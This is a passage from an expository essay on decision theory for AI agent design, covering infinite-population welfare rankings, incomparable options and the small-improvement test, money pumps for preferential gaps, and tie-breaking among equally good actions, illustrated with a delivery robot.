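For example, the designer could subtract 1,000 from total welfare for every person killed. Replacing the 1,000 people would then carry a penalty of 1,000,000, far more than a gain of one unit could justify. A gain of 1,000,001 would still justify it, and if possible gains have no upper limit, a large enough gain can outweigh any finite penalty. The designer could instead give absolute priority to not killing people. A robot that ranked plans this way would refuse any delivery that raised the risk of its killing someone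 by one in a billion, however valuable the parcel.

The designer also has to decide whose killings count. If everyone's count equally, the agent will kill one person to stop somebody else from killing two. If only the agent's own killings count, it will not, but two agents with the same design will then have different aims, because each cares only about the killings it commits itself.

A utility function over histories also requires the agent to know about the past. Two situations may look the same now even though only one followed a massacre, so the agent has to rely on records and memory. The function should depend on what happened rather than on what the agent remembers. Otherwise, the agent could raise its utility by erasing its memory.

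A utility function could also give extra weight to people who already exist. If their welfare counted double, newcomers would need more than twice as much welfare to justify replacing them. This gives up anonymity between existing and future people. The weights would also change whenever someone is born, so an agent might make plans for future people that it would reject once they were alive.

### Indifference and ambivalence

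Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, discuss a related complaint that arises even when nobody kills anyone. Connie, a consequentialist, has enough antidote to save only one of two poisoned people. Total welfare will be the same whichever of them she saves, and she feels as indifferent as if she were choosing between a $20 bill and two tens. Connie seems to be making a moral mistake, because people are not interchangeable in the way banknotes are, and she ought to feel torn between them.

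Chappell and Meissner think a utilitarian can agree. On their view, each person's welfare is a separate good with the same weight as anyone else's. Saving one person does not cancel the loss of the other, so Connie has good reason to feel ambivalent and to regret the death. They compare her to an art lover who rightly smothers a fire with one painting to save five others, but still misses that painting.

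Suppose each patient would gain 40 units of welfare from the antidote. The possible results are (40, 0) and (0, 40), which both sum to 40. Connie regrets that one patient gains nothing, which the sum does not show. So something can be at stake in a choice between two worlds with equal utility.

However, the reply leaves the ranking unchanged, so it does not answer the replacement argument. An agent that valued every person separately and equally would still replace everyone for a gain of one unit, although it would have reason to regret every death. If Connie were instead so torn that even a slightly better outlook for one patient did not settle her choice, she would have a preferential gap, which no utility function can represent.

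### Infinitely many people

With finitely many people, anonymity is compatible with strong Pareto, the principle that a world is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. The two can conflict when there are infinitely many people. Askell argues that the infinite case deserves attention because measurements of the curvature of space are consistent with an infinite universe, and some leading theories of its early expansion predict infinitely many inhabited regions.

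Two worlds contain the same infinitely many people, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In the first, called Even, every even-numbered person has a welfare of 1 and every odd-numbered person has 0. The second, called Even-plus, is the same except that person 1 also has 1. By strong Pareto, Even-plus is better. But two rounds of swaps between neighbours turn Even into Even-plus.

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | … |
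|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |
| After swapping 1 with 2, 3 with 4, 5 with 6, … | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … |
| After swapping 2 with 3, 4 with 5, 6 with 7, … | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | … |

The last row is Even-plus. Full anonymity, which allows infinitely many people to exchange lives at once, makes all three rows equally good, so it contradicts strong Pareto. In a finite population, swaps can't increase the number of people with a welfare of 1. Here every 1 moves towards the start of the line and every 0 moves away from it, and because the line never ends, no 0 is left over. Luc Van Liedekerke published a similar pair of worlds in 1995.

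According to Askell, most theorists keep Pareto and weaken anonymity. The usual substitute is finite anonymity, under which two worlds tie if rearranging finitely many people's lives turns one into the other. This cannot conflict with strong Pareto, because the rearrangement doesn't change the affected people's total welfare, so if anyone gains, someone else loses.

Finite anonymity allows some very unfair rankings, though. Luc Lauwers invented a rule that uses only the limit of the even-numbered people's welfare. It gives the lists 0, 1, 0, 1, … and 5, 1, 5, 1, … the same value, although half the people are much better off in the second. Yet the rule satisfies finite anonymity, since finitely many changes never affect a limit.

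Lauwers proposed a stronger condition that divides the line of people into blocks of equal length and also allows rearrangements inside every block at once. It allows the first round of swaps in the table but not the second, because some of those swaps always cross from one block into the next. The condition is still compatible with strong Pareto. But the way we number the people determines which rearrangements fit into the blocks, and Askell points out that people have no natural order.

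Each round of swaps is harmless by itself, since repeating it puts everyone back where they started, but together the rounds create an endless chain along which lives move without ever returning. *There can be equitable social welfare orders but no fair voting system* (2026) shows that a ranking that may leave some worlds unranked can satisfy strong Pareto and treat every rearrangement in a family as a tie if and only if the family is "cycle-finite", which rules out such chains.

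A designer's choice between two worlds can also depend on whether they compare welfare by generation or by person. Askell compares two plans that spread the same infinite population differently over time. Under the first, each generation has three people with a welfare of 1 each. Under the second, each generation has one person with a welfare of 2. Comparing generations favors the first plan, because each generation has a total welfare of 3 instead of 2, while comparing people favors the second, because each person has a welfare of 2 instead of 1.

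### Basu and Mitra's theorem

Finite anonymity removes the contradiction but does not give the designer a utility function. *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity* (Basu and Mitra, 2003) proves that no real-valued function of infinite lists of welfare levels satisfies both finite anonymity and strong Pareto.

Two levels of welfare, 0 and 1, are enough for a proof. Assign each person a different rational number between 0 and 1, using every such number. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let A(r) be the world in which everyone whose number is below r has a welfare of 1 and everyone else has 0. Let B(r) be the same world, except that one more person has a welfare of 1. B(r) is better than A(r) by strong Pareto.

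Now take a larger real number s. Infinitely many people have numbers between r and s, and all of them have a welfare of 1 in A(s). If the extra person in B(r) has 0 in A(s), swap that person's life with the life of someone between r and s who has 0 in B(r). By finite anonymity, the swap leaves the value of B(r) unchanged. Everyone with a 1 now also has a 1 in A(s), where infinitely many others have a 1 as well, so A(s) is better. If U represents the ranking, then

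U(A(r)) < U(B(r)) < U(A(s)) < U(B(s)).

So for every real number r there is a gap between U(A(r)) and U(B(r)), and none of these gaps overlap. As with the lexicographic order, each gap would contain a rational number that is in no other gap. But there are fewer rational numbers than real numbers, so no such U can exist.

A designer could give up the numbers and keep a complete ranking. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings with both properties exist, but his proof relies on the axiom of choice, which guarantees that certain objects exist without providing a way to construct them. *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman, 2024) notes that later work showed that nobody can describe such a ranking explicitly, so a designer couldn't program one.

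We can construct a usable function if we give up anonymity. Suppose we multiply the welfare of person n by 1/2ⁿ and add the results. Even is then worth 1/3 and Even-plus is worth 5/6, so Even-plus ranks higher, as strong Pareto requires. But swapping the lives of persons 1 and 2 in Even raises its value from 1/3 to 7/12. Discounting future rewards has the same effect on people who live at different times, because earlier welfare counts for more.

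The designer could instead weaken Pareto and require only that a world be better if everyone in it is better off. If welfare is always a whole number from 0 to 10, the welfare of the worst-off person works as a utility function. It ignores who has which life, even when infinitely many people trade places, and it rises whenever everyone's welfare rises. But it gives Even and Even-plus the same value, 0, so the improvement for person 1 doesn't increase utility.

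This solution does not extend to every scale of welfare. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026) show in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* that a real-valued function can combine anonymity with this weaker Pareto condition, or with a related one they call almost weak Pareto, only if the scale does not contain a sequence of levels ordered like the integers, with no highest or lowest level. If it does, we can put one person on each level of the sequence and then move everyone up to the next. Everyone is better off, but the new world is only a rearrangement of the old one. Even a continuous scale from 0 to 1 contains such a sequence: …, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ….

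### Incomparable infinite worlds

We can also be impartial without requiring rearranged worlds to tie. Goodman and Lederman use a condition called permutation invariance: if one world is at least as good as another, this remains true when we rearrange the people in both worlds in the same way. The comparison between Even-plus and Even satisfies this condition, because it holds no matter who gains.

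Permutation invariance is compatible with strong Pareto, but Askell proved that no complete ranking satisfies both. To see why, compare Even with a world called Odd, in which every odd-numbered person has welfare 1 and everyone else has 0. Swapping 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and so on turns each world into the other. If Even were better than Odd, then by permutation invariance Odd would also be better than Even, so neither is better.

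Odd and Even are not equally good either, so they are unranked. Let Even-minus be the same as Even except that person 2 has a welfare of 0. By strong Pareto, Even is better than Even-minus, so if Odd were exactly as good as Even, Odd would be better than Even-minus too. But leaving person 2 in place and swapping person 1 with 4, 3 with 6, 5 with 8 and so on turns Odd into Even-minus and Even-minus into Odd. Even-minus would then also have to be better than Odd, which is impossible.

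In her thesis, Askell shows that this kind of incomparability is very common among infinite worlds, including worlds that share no people. Her argument assumes the Pareto principle, transitivity, and two principles that prevent a ranking from depending on which particular people exist. She argues that giving up any of the four would be highly undesirable. But accepting all four creates serious problems for theories of right action, because we have no satisfactory way to choose between acts whose results are incomparable.

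Some infinite worlds can still be compared. One method is to subtract each person's welfare in the first world from their welfare in the second and add up the differences. From Even to Even-plus, the differences add up to 1, so Even-plus is better. If Ann and Ben swap lives and nobody else is affected, the differences are −2 and 2, so the worlds tie. From Even to Odd, the differences are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, and their sum depends on the order we add them in, so the method doesn't rank these worlds.

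Goodman and Lederman prove that, when each world contains only finitely many different welfare levels, no ranking that satisfies their conditions compares more pairs than this one. Besides strong Pareto and permutation invariance, they require that mixing two worlds with a third in the same proportions, person by person, never reverses a judgment that one is at least as good as the other. If a designer gives every infinite world a real number anyway, the function will violate strong Pareto or permutation invariance, whether Odd and Even get equal or unequal numbers.

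## Testing whether two worlds are equal or only unranked

Even worlds with finitely many people can be hard to rank. Suppose the designer asks the owner of the hallway to compare a world in which the parcel arrives and the vase breaks with one in which the parcel never arrives and the vase survives. She thinks it over and says she prefers neither. Giving both worlds a utility of 5 would be right only if she regards them as exactly equal. She may instead have a preferential gap, or the difference may be too small for her to notice, or she may not have decided yet. To find out, the designer can improve one of the worlds slightly and ask her again.

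### The small-improvement argument

Let A be the world where the parcel is delivered and the vase is broken, and B the world where the parcel is undelivered and the vase is intact. A+ is the same as A except that the parcel arrives ten minutes earlier, and the owner prefers A+ to A. Philosophers call such an improvement a sweetening. If A and B are equal, A+ must be better than B, because it is better than A, which is exactly as good as B. So if the owner still has no preference between A+ and B, A and B were not equal.

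No utility function can represent her answers. Since she has no preference between B and either version of A, the numbers would have to satisfy

U(A) = U(B) = U(A+).

But she prefers A+ to A, which requires U(A+) > U(A).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the argument to a hint by Leonard Savage in 1954 and a 1958 version that R. Duncan Luce credited to Howard Raiffa. Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974 as an argument about preferences, and Joseph Raz later applied it to judgments about value. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) compares a career as a corporate lawyer with one as a philosopher, with the details filled in so that neither seems better. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary makes the legal career better than it was, but it still doesn't seem better than the philosophical one.

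Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* includes this test in its definition of indifference. An agent is indifferent between two options only if any improvement or worsening of either one would create a preference. Most of us are indifferent between two identical envelopes that each hold three dollar bills, since adding a bill to either would make us prefer it. Someone who can't choose between working as an accountant at one salary and as a clown at another probably still couldn't if one salary rose by a dollar, and so isn't indifferent between them.

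The test can rule out a tie but cannot prove one. If A is worth 4.9 to the owner, B is worth 5, and the earlier arrival adds 0.2, then A+ beats B even though A and B are not equal. The designer should also sweeten B. If adding 0.2 to either world makes it preferred, the original difference was less than 0.2, and smaller sweeteners can lower that limit.

The change also has to be an improvement by the standards of the agent being tested. Repainting the hallway won't make the robot prefer a delivery with an intact vase to one with a broken vase, because it doesn't care about paint. A better test is to offer it two plans, each with a 90% chance of delivery, one of which breaks the vase. If we raise the chance of delivery to 91% in either plan, the robot prefers that plan, as it should if the two were tied.

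### Differences too small to notice

The row of coffee cups in the first section comes from Luce, whose 1956 version has 401 cups, ranging from one cube of sugar to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube. Psychologists call the smallest difference a person can detect a just-noticeable difference.

A drinker who can't taste steps this small can fail the small-improvement test without having a preferential gap. Suppose the drinker reports a preference only when two utilities differ by more than 1. If A is worth 0, B is worth 0.7 and A+ is worth 1.4, the drinker prefers A+ to A but reports no preference between B and either of them. The owner gave the same answers about the parcel and the vase.

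A second improvement can rule out this explanation. Let A++ be a world in which the parcel arrives twenty minutes early, and suppose the owner reliably prefers A++ to A+ and A+ to A. If her threshold is always 1, A++ must be worth at least 2 more than A, so B can't be within 1 of both. If she has no preference between B and any of the three, no fixed threshold explains her answers.

Her threshold might be larger when the options are less alike, perhaps because two arrival times are easier to compare than a parcel and a vase. But then the imprecision comes from the comparison, and better eyesight or a finer sense of taste wouldn't remove it. Chang makes a similar point about coffee and tea. We might not notice an extra grain of sugar, but we can easily tell a sharp, pungent coffee from a fragrant jasmine tea, and we may still find that neither tastes better.

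### Explanations of a failed test

Perhaps one option is better or the two are equal, and we just don't know which. Chang thinks this is hard to believe about the coffee and the tea, because the drinker is the authority on which tastes better to her. For cases where nobody has that authority, she imagines a committee that compares the published work of two philosophers. The members read everything, consult outside experts, argue at length, and conclude that neither shows more talent. They seem to have evidence that neither is better, in addition to lacking evidence that one is. Anyone who insists they are wrong has to explain why careful people make this mistake so often. The reply has some force, but feeling that an inquiry is finished is weak evidence when the subject is as hard to judge as philosophical talent.

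Raz concluded that the options in such cases are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. Chang thinks they may stand in a fourth relation, which she calls parity. Suppose neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative and they are not equally creative. Suppose also that a line of sculptors starts with Michelangelo and ends with a very bad sculptor, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor because he is clearly more creative. Chang holds that one such small change can't make comparable artists incomparable. If so, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo.

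Arguments with many small steps are risky, since removing one hair never seems to make a man bald, yet removing all of them does. Chang argues that her own small-step argument doesn't depend on vagueness in this way. Boot rejects her argument and sides with Raz.

John Broome thinks vagueness explains the whole pattern. "Better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, and in a borderline case it is neither true nor false that one option is better. He argues mainly from a "collapsing principle": if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. Suppose we improve x by small steps, starting in a region where neither option is better. If the region has a vague upper edge, we reach a point where it is false that y is better but no longer false that x is better. By the principle, x is already better there, so the case is not borderline after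 all. Broome concludes that incomparability and vagueness cannot exist together, and that we should give up incomparability because vagueness is undeniable.

Several philosophers have published counterexamples to the principle, but the vagueness view doesn't depend on it. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson argues that vagueness explains most of the puzzling features of these cases without the principle. In *The small improvement argument* (2008), Espinoza objects that the test cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness, because a small improvement also fails to settle a borderline case.

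Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020), in *The Case for Comparability*, deny that incomparability exists. They argue that whenever any comparative in natural language, such as "at least as good as", applies to each of two things, it must hold between them in at least one direction. They say that without this rule we can't explain why certain inferences are plainly valid. Some of their arguments start from the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) replies to those arguments. If Dorr and colleagues are right, a failed test must come from ignorance, vagueness or something similar.

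The designer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because none of the explanations justifies giving A and B the same number. The dispute is also largely about which world is better, and the owner can lack a preference even if one world is better. The designer can represent her attitude with several utility functions, and count her as preferring one world to another only when all the functions rank it higher. For example, two functions could both assign 10 to the delivery and 1 to the early arrival, while one assigns 8 to the vase and the other assigns 12.

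| World | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| A: delivered, broken | 10 | 10 |
| A+: delivered early, broken | 11 | 11 |
| B: undelivered, intact | 8 | 12 |

Both functions rank A+ above A, but they rank B differently. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. It proves that a family of utility functions can represent incomplete preferences under suitable conditions, though the family may have to be uncountably large.

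### Evidence from choices

So far the owner has been able to say that she has no preference, but an observer who sees only what people choose has less information. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of a consumer who buys three apples and four oranges when five apples and two oranges cost the same. Under the standard theory of revealed preference, which assumes completeness, the observer infers that the consumer prefers the first bundle. But the consumer could also have been indifferent, or undecided and in a hurry.

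If a consumer faces the same choice repeatedly and sometimes picks one bundle and sometimes the other, they probably don't have a stable strict preference, but the bundles could be either equal or unranked. We can then improve one bundle by adding something the consumer clearly wants, such as an extra orange. If the bundles were equal, the consumer should now pick the improved one every time, but if they were unranked, the choices may stay mixed.

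A choice among A, A+ and B distinguishes equal worlds from unranked ones even more clearly. Suppose somebody is willing to pick either A or B when those are the only options, and always picks A+ over A. If A and B are equal, A+ is better than both, so this person should always pick A+ from the three. If A and B are unranked, the person may pick A+ or B, but should never pick A.

Picking B here breaks a standard rule, the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this rule, if someone is willing to pick A when B is available, then whenever they would pick B from a set that also contains A, they must be willing to pick A too. In 2006 the economists Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok proposed a weaker condition that allows this pattern. As *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) explains, choices that satisfy their condition can come from an incomplete preference. Someone with such a preference may reject A because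 A+ is better without having to reject B too.

Some apparent gaps in people's preferences may actually be inconsistencies. Michael Mandler argued in 2005 that people with incomplete preferences can make intransitive choices without being irrational. *Ever since Ellsberg* reports an experiment on choice under uncertainty in which incompleteness and intransitivity appeared together, although the usual models allow only one or the other.

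Questions that make respondents name a winner every time can also hide that two worlds are unranked, because respondents can't report that they have no preference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that forcing a choice this way can make a fully rational person look irrational. The same problem affects the human comparisons that developers use to train AI systems.

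An observer can also give people one option and offer to swap it for the other. Someone who is indifferent should swap in either direction if paid a cent, while someone for whom the options are unranked may refuse both swaps, even for a dollar. But people also refuse swaps because trading is a nuisance, so the observer should check that they would accept a dollar to trade one envelope for an identical one.

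### A money pump for preferential gaps

If preferential gaps were irrational, the designer would have a reason to ask the owner to keep thinking until she either declared a tie or formed a preference. The usual argument that they are irrational is a money pump, like the one that cost the stamp collector thirty cents.

Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2023) describes Mira, who loves marbles and matchsticks for very different reasons. She has five of each. She has no preference between keeping them and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, and she would still have no preference if the trade were for five matchsticks. Let B be five matchsticks and five marbles, A be nine matchsticks and three marbles, and A+ be ten matchsticks and three marbles. Suppose Mira starts with A+ instead.

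1. A trader offers her B for A+. She has no preference between them, so she may accept, and she does.
2. The trader offers her A for B. She has no preference here either, and accepts again.
3. She now has nine matchsticks and three marbles, one matchstick fewer than she started with, and has gained nothing in return.

A tie between A+ and B would have protected Mira, because she would then have preferred B to A and refused the second trade. A strict preference would also have protected her, stopping her at the first trade if she preferred A+ to B and at the second if she preferred B to A+.

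The stamp collector's preferences required every trade, while Mira's only allow them. Johan Gustafsson, who defended the argument in a 2022 book, thinks that allowing them is bad enough. On his view, what an agent may rationally choose at any point depends only on what it can still get from there. Mira can no longer get A+ when the trader offers her A for B, so A+ can't make accepting A wrong. If each trade is permissible, Mira could throw away a matchstick while being perfectly rational, and Gustafsson blames the gap in her preferences for that.

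Bales (*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, 2023) suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds as a prediction about how advanced AI would behave, though he doesn't defend this at length. He also notes that nobody has found a money pump for continuity, another of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. So even if money pumps rule out incomplete preferences, they don't show that an agent must maximise expected utility.

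### Avoiding the loss without closing the gap

Mira can protect herself with a policy Thornley suggests: never settle for an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. When the trader offers A, she refuses because she remembers turning down A+. She still has no preference between A and B, and if she had started with B, she could have accepted A.

This policy contradicts Gustafsson's premise, because it makes the right choice depend on an option Mira can no longer have. The premise is attractive for an agent that cares only about what it will own at the end. But Mira is refusing A because she is carrying out a sensible plan, not because she has come to value A less. It seems odd to call her irrational for avoiding a loss that the premise would allow.

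If she knows about both offers in advance, she can choose a whole plan at the start. She can keep A+, trade it for B and stop, or make both trades. Making both trades is worse than keeping A+, so she rules that plan out and picks either of the others. Decision theorists call an agent who chooses a plan and sticks to it a resolute chooser.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, turns this into a general rule. At each point, the agent considers the plans that are acceptable from there and excludes any that another of those plans beat at an earlier point. He proves that agents who follow the rule and reason backwards from the end of a decision problem never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. He also proves weaker results for agents who look ahead without reasoning backwards. So a preferential gap doesn't have to leave an agent worse off, as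 long as the agent can remember and plan.

### Completing preferences by contract

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell give a different argument that gaps are a disadvantage. In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree. Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy are worth 1, 2 and 3 to David, and 2, 3 and 1 to John. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. Treated as one agent, the pair has a preferential gap of the kind that the small-improvement test detects.

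Suppose John and David have an even chance of starting with mushroom and being able to swap it for anchovy, or starting with anchovy and being able to swap it for pepperoni. John would veto the swap to anchovy, and David would veto the swap to pepperoni. They can do better if they agree beforehand to give up one or both vetoes.

| Agreement | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
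| Both keep their vetoes | 2 | 1.5 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 2.5 | 2 |
| Only John gives up his veto | 3 | 1 |
| Only David gives up his veto | 1.5 | 2.5 |

If both give up their vetoes, the chance of anchovy stays at one half and pepperoni replaces mushroom, so both gain. If one swap is more likely than the other, they can randomize the agreement. For example, if they are twice as likely to start with anchovy as with mushroom, David can give up his veto with probability one half, which again leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with gaps like this one have an incentive to replace them with preferences. The pair then ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom, as a single utility function could.

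Thornley replied that the loss comes from vetoing trades one at a time. He proposed that an agent should reject a sequence of trades only if another available sequence is at least as good according to all the agent's utility functions and better according to at least one. If John and David apply this rule to the plans in the table, they reject only the plan in which both keep their vetoes, and they may pick any of the other three. If they can't foresee the offers, they never learn that they missed a better pizza, so the loss gives them no reason to change their preferences.

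Wentworth answered that an agent can think ahead without knowing which trades will come up, and that small decision trees are poor models of the real world. Thornley responded that the agent can assign probabilities to future offers, as in the pizza example. How well this works depends on how good the agent's model of the future is. If the model is poor, someone with a better one, such as the agent's designer, may still gain by filling in the agent's missing preferences, though the designer may also have reasons to leave them out.

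Following a plan could gradually turn into having complete preferences, if every arbitrary choice binds the agent later. Petersen distinguishes what an agent chooses from what it was allowed to choose. Once a mule that can't compare hay with water sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. For agents that don't know what choices lie ahead, Petersen proves that the gaps in their preferences never close completely in problems without chance events. If no new options appear, none of the gaps close. Thornley concedes that an agent that follows his rule may have no objection to closing its gaps, even if it has no reason to do so.

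### Gaps and gambles

Lederman found a problem for preferential gaps that doesn't involve trading. Suppose Mira has no preference between keeping what she has and either of two exchanges: giving up two marbles for four matchsticks, or two matchsticks for four marbles. Somebody offers to toss a coin to decide which exchange she makes. It seems she shouldn't prefer the coin toss to keeping what she has, because she doesn't prefer either of its possible results.

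But the independence axiom and a modest assumption about risk imply that she should. The assumption is that Mira is indifferent between what she has and an even chance of gaining or losing four matchsticks, and likewise for marbles. By independence, she is also indifferent between what she has and a gamble with four equally likely results: gain four matchsticks, lose four matchsticks, gain four marbles, or lose four marbles.

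If we add four marbles to the result in which she loses matchsticks, and four matchsticks to the result in which she loses marbles, Mira should prefer the improved gamble to what she has. In two of its four results, she gains four matchsticks and loses either no marbles or four, and that risk is as bad for her as losing two marbles for certain. In the other two, she gains four marbles and loses an average of two matchsticks. The improved gamble is therefore worth exactly as much to her as the coin toss, so she should also prefer the coin toss to what she has.

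The puzzle doesn't arise if Mira has a fixed exchange rate between marbles and matchsticks. The two exchanges together would give her two more of each, so at least one would have to be an improvement. Lederman considers giving up independence in some cases, or accepting that an agent may prefer a gamble without preferring any of its prizes. He also asks whether the puzzle is a reason to think that rational preferences must be complete. It seems a better reason than the money pump, because memory and planning don't solve the puzzle. But it is only as strong as the case for independence, and many people's choices violate independence.

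### From pattern to diagnosis

In the table, A+ and A++ are versions of A. The person reliably prefers A+ to A and A++ to A+.

| Observed pattern | Diagnosis | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The person picks A over B once | Could be a preference, a tie or a gap | Repeat the choice and allow "no preference" as an answer |
| The person picks A over B every time | Probably a preference for A | Sweeten B until the choice changes |
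| The choices are mixed, and any small sweetening of either option settles them | A tie, or a difference smaller than the sweetening | Use smaller sweeteners |
| The choices are mixed, and A+ doesn't settle them | Not an exact tie; perhaps a difference too small to notice | Offer A++ against B |
| The choices stay mixed with A, A+ and A++ | A gap, vagueness or ignorance, but not a fixed threshold | Give the person more information and time |
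| More information settles the choice | Ignorance | Repeat the sweetening test with the new information |
| From A, A+ and B, the person picks A+ or B but never A | A gap, if the pattern is stable | Check other trios for intransitive choices |
| The person trades A+ for B, then B for A | A gap, together with poor memory or planning | Announce both offers in advance |

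## Predicting what a maximiser does when options tie

Suppose the sweetening test confirms that the robot's two routes have exactly equal utility, at 9 each. The designer still can't tell from the utility function which route the robot will take. Maximising expected utility only narrows the options to a set of best actions, so something else has to determine which of those the robot chooses.

### The set of best actions

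If A is the set of available actions and EU(a) is the expected utility of action a, the best actions are

B = {a in A : EU(a) ≥ EU(b) for every b in A}.

Mathematicians call this set the argmax. When there are finitely many actions, it has at least one member. An agent is a maximiser if it always takes an action in B, however it breaks ties. Suppose the robot can take the short route, take the long route, or stay at its charger, and staying has utility 0. B contains the two routes, so we can predict that the robot will leave the charger, but not whether it will pass the vase.

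The robot could also choose at random, taking the short route with probability p and the long route otherwise. Its expected utility is then 9p + 9(1 − p) = 9 for every p. The short route breaks the vase 30% of the time, so the robot breaks a vase on a fraction 0.3p of its trips. Any breakage rate from 0 to 30% is therefore compatible with perfect maximisation. Two robots with the same utility function and beliefs could be at opposite ends of that range, and a software update could move a robot from one end to the other without changing its utility function.

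### Buridan's ass

According to an old objection, an agent with no preference between its options can't act. In the usual story, a hungry donkey stands midway between two identical bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to choose one over the other. The donkey is named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, but the puzzle is older. Aristotle mentioned a man who is equally hungry and thirsty, and the theologian al-Ghazali (d. 1111) described a man between two equally tempting dates. *God's problem of multiple choice* (2005) lists other versions: two roads of equal length in Buridan, two ladies of the court in Pierre Bayle, and two fresh dollar bills in Nicholas Rescher.

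A donkey between two equally good bales of hay has three options: eat the left bale, eat the right bale, or starve. If eating either bale is worth 1 and starving is worth 0, eating either one maximises utility and starving does not. A rational agent therefore doesn't need a strict ranking of all its options to avoid starving. In *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, Shao (2025) observes that in such cases every choice except inaction appears rational.

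Forbidding ties would also let the donkey eat, but it would change some of the donkey's other choices. If the left bale has higher utility by some amount, however small, the donkey will turn down any improvement to the right bale worth less than that amount. By contrast, if the bales are tied and the donkey happens to go left, adding one straw to the right bale is enough to make it go right.

Inaction is a danger only when waiting doesn't lower utility. The robot's utility doesn't depend on when the parcel arrives, so leaving now and leaving in a minute may both be worth 9. Suppose the robot decides afresh every minute, always expects to leave a minute later, and happens to wait whenever the two options tie. It will wait forever, because each minute it takes an action it believes is among the best but wrongly predicts what it will do next. A robot that compares whole plans avoids this, because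 the plan of never leaving is worth 0.

### Picking and choosing

In a 1977 essay, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking. Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, quotes their definition of choosing: we choose when differences in our preferences determine which option we take. When options tie and we are strictly indifferent, we pick, as a shopper does in front of a row of identical soup cans. Ullmann-Margalit thinks picking is everywhere in commercial societies, and that life in them would be much harder if people tried to choose every time.

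In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone distinguishes picking from acting on a hunch, following a brute desire and drawing lots. If the shopper has a hunch that the left can is fresher, she has weak evidence in its favour, and if she simply wants the left can, she has a preference. The cans aren't tied in either case. Stone also argues that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. The shopper can justify taking a can of soup, but she has no reason to take this can instead of the one beside it, and doesn't need one.

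When a shopper takes the left of two identical soup cans, something must still explain why she took that one. Leibniz held that small, unnoticed perceptions always tip the will one way, and Spinoza thought it irrational to regard two options as truly equal. Champagne (2015), in *Don’t Be an Ass*, replies that both are refusing to admit that ties happen. However precisely we weigh the cans, at some point they match perfectly or the shopper stops caring. He also points out that indifference can't be the explanation, because it may come before an action but can't prompt one. He prefers to accept picking as a power of its own. The social theorist Jon Elster had suggested that some value-neutral feature leads the agent to an option, such as the option catching her eye. Champagne objects that adding a cause like this turns picking into choosing.

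This objection doesn't work for machines. Some detail of the robot's program or hardware causes it to turn left, and an engineer can often find out which. But that cause doesn't make the left route better by the robot's utility function, and the robot would still take the other route if it were slightly improved. So a pick can have a complete causal explanation without becoming a choice. Elster's idea seems right for people too, if they stop taking the eye-catching can as soon as the one next to it costs a cent less.

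Rescher proposed choosing at random. Oeconomist's *Decision-Time for the Donkey* (2013), a blog essay on the 1969 version of Rescher's study of the puzzle, quotes him as calling this the only wholly satisfactory way of deciding between equivalent claims. For less important decisions, he allowed people to randomise in their heads. The essay objects that people show marked biases when they try to produce random numbers this way. It also questions whether random selection is as fair as Rescher supposed, since people complain about bad luck too. Fairness matters when the options are two people's claims to the same thing, but the donkey can always go left without wronging anyone.

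Randomising also requires decisions. Someone who tosses a coin has to decide which coin to use and which side stands for which option, and can't keep settling these by tossing more coins forever. The philosopher Eugene Chislenko asks why we shouldn't settle the original question in whatever way we settle these. Shao answers that a coin can reduce regret. Suppose a diner remembers that one of two restaurants is worth 10 and the other 5, but not which is which. Either is worth 7.5 on average. If people regret a bad dinner less when they chose the restaurant by coin toss, tossing the coin is better than just picking one. Shao tentatively extends this to a diner who is 51% sure that the first restaurant is the better one. Going there is worth 7.55 before regret and tossing the coin is worth 7.5, so tossing is better if it saves more than 0.05 in regret. Both diners care about how the decision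 is made as well as about the dinner. The robot doesn't care how the decision is made, so for the robot a coin toss ties with the two routes.

Picking at random is safe only among options that are equal. *Randomization vs. Selection* shows that a person who systematically randomises between options they can't compare may end up in a chain of losing trades, like the one in which Mira lost a matchstick. The person can avoid these losses by deliberately selecting one of the options. When options tie exactly, each is worth as much as the one it replaces, so no sequence of swaps between them can lower the agent's utility.

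### Lamport's principle

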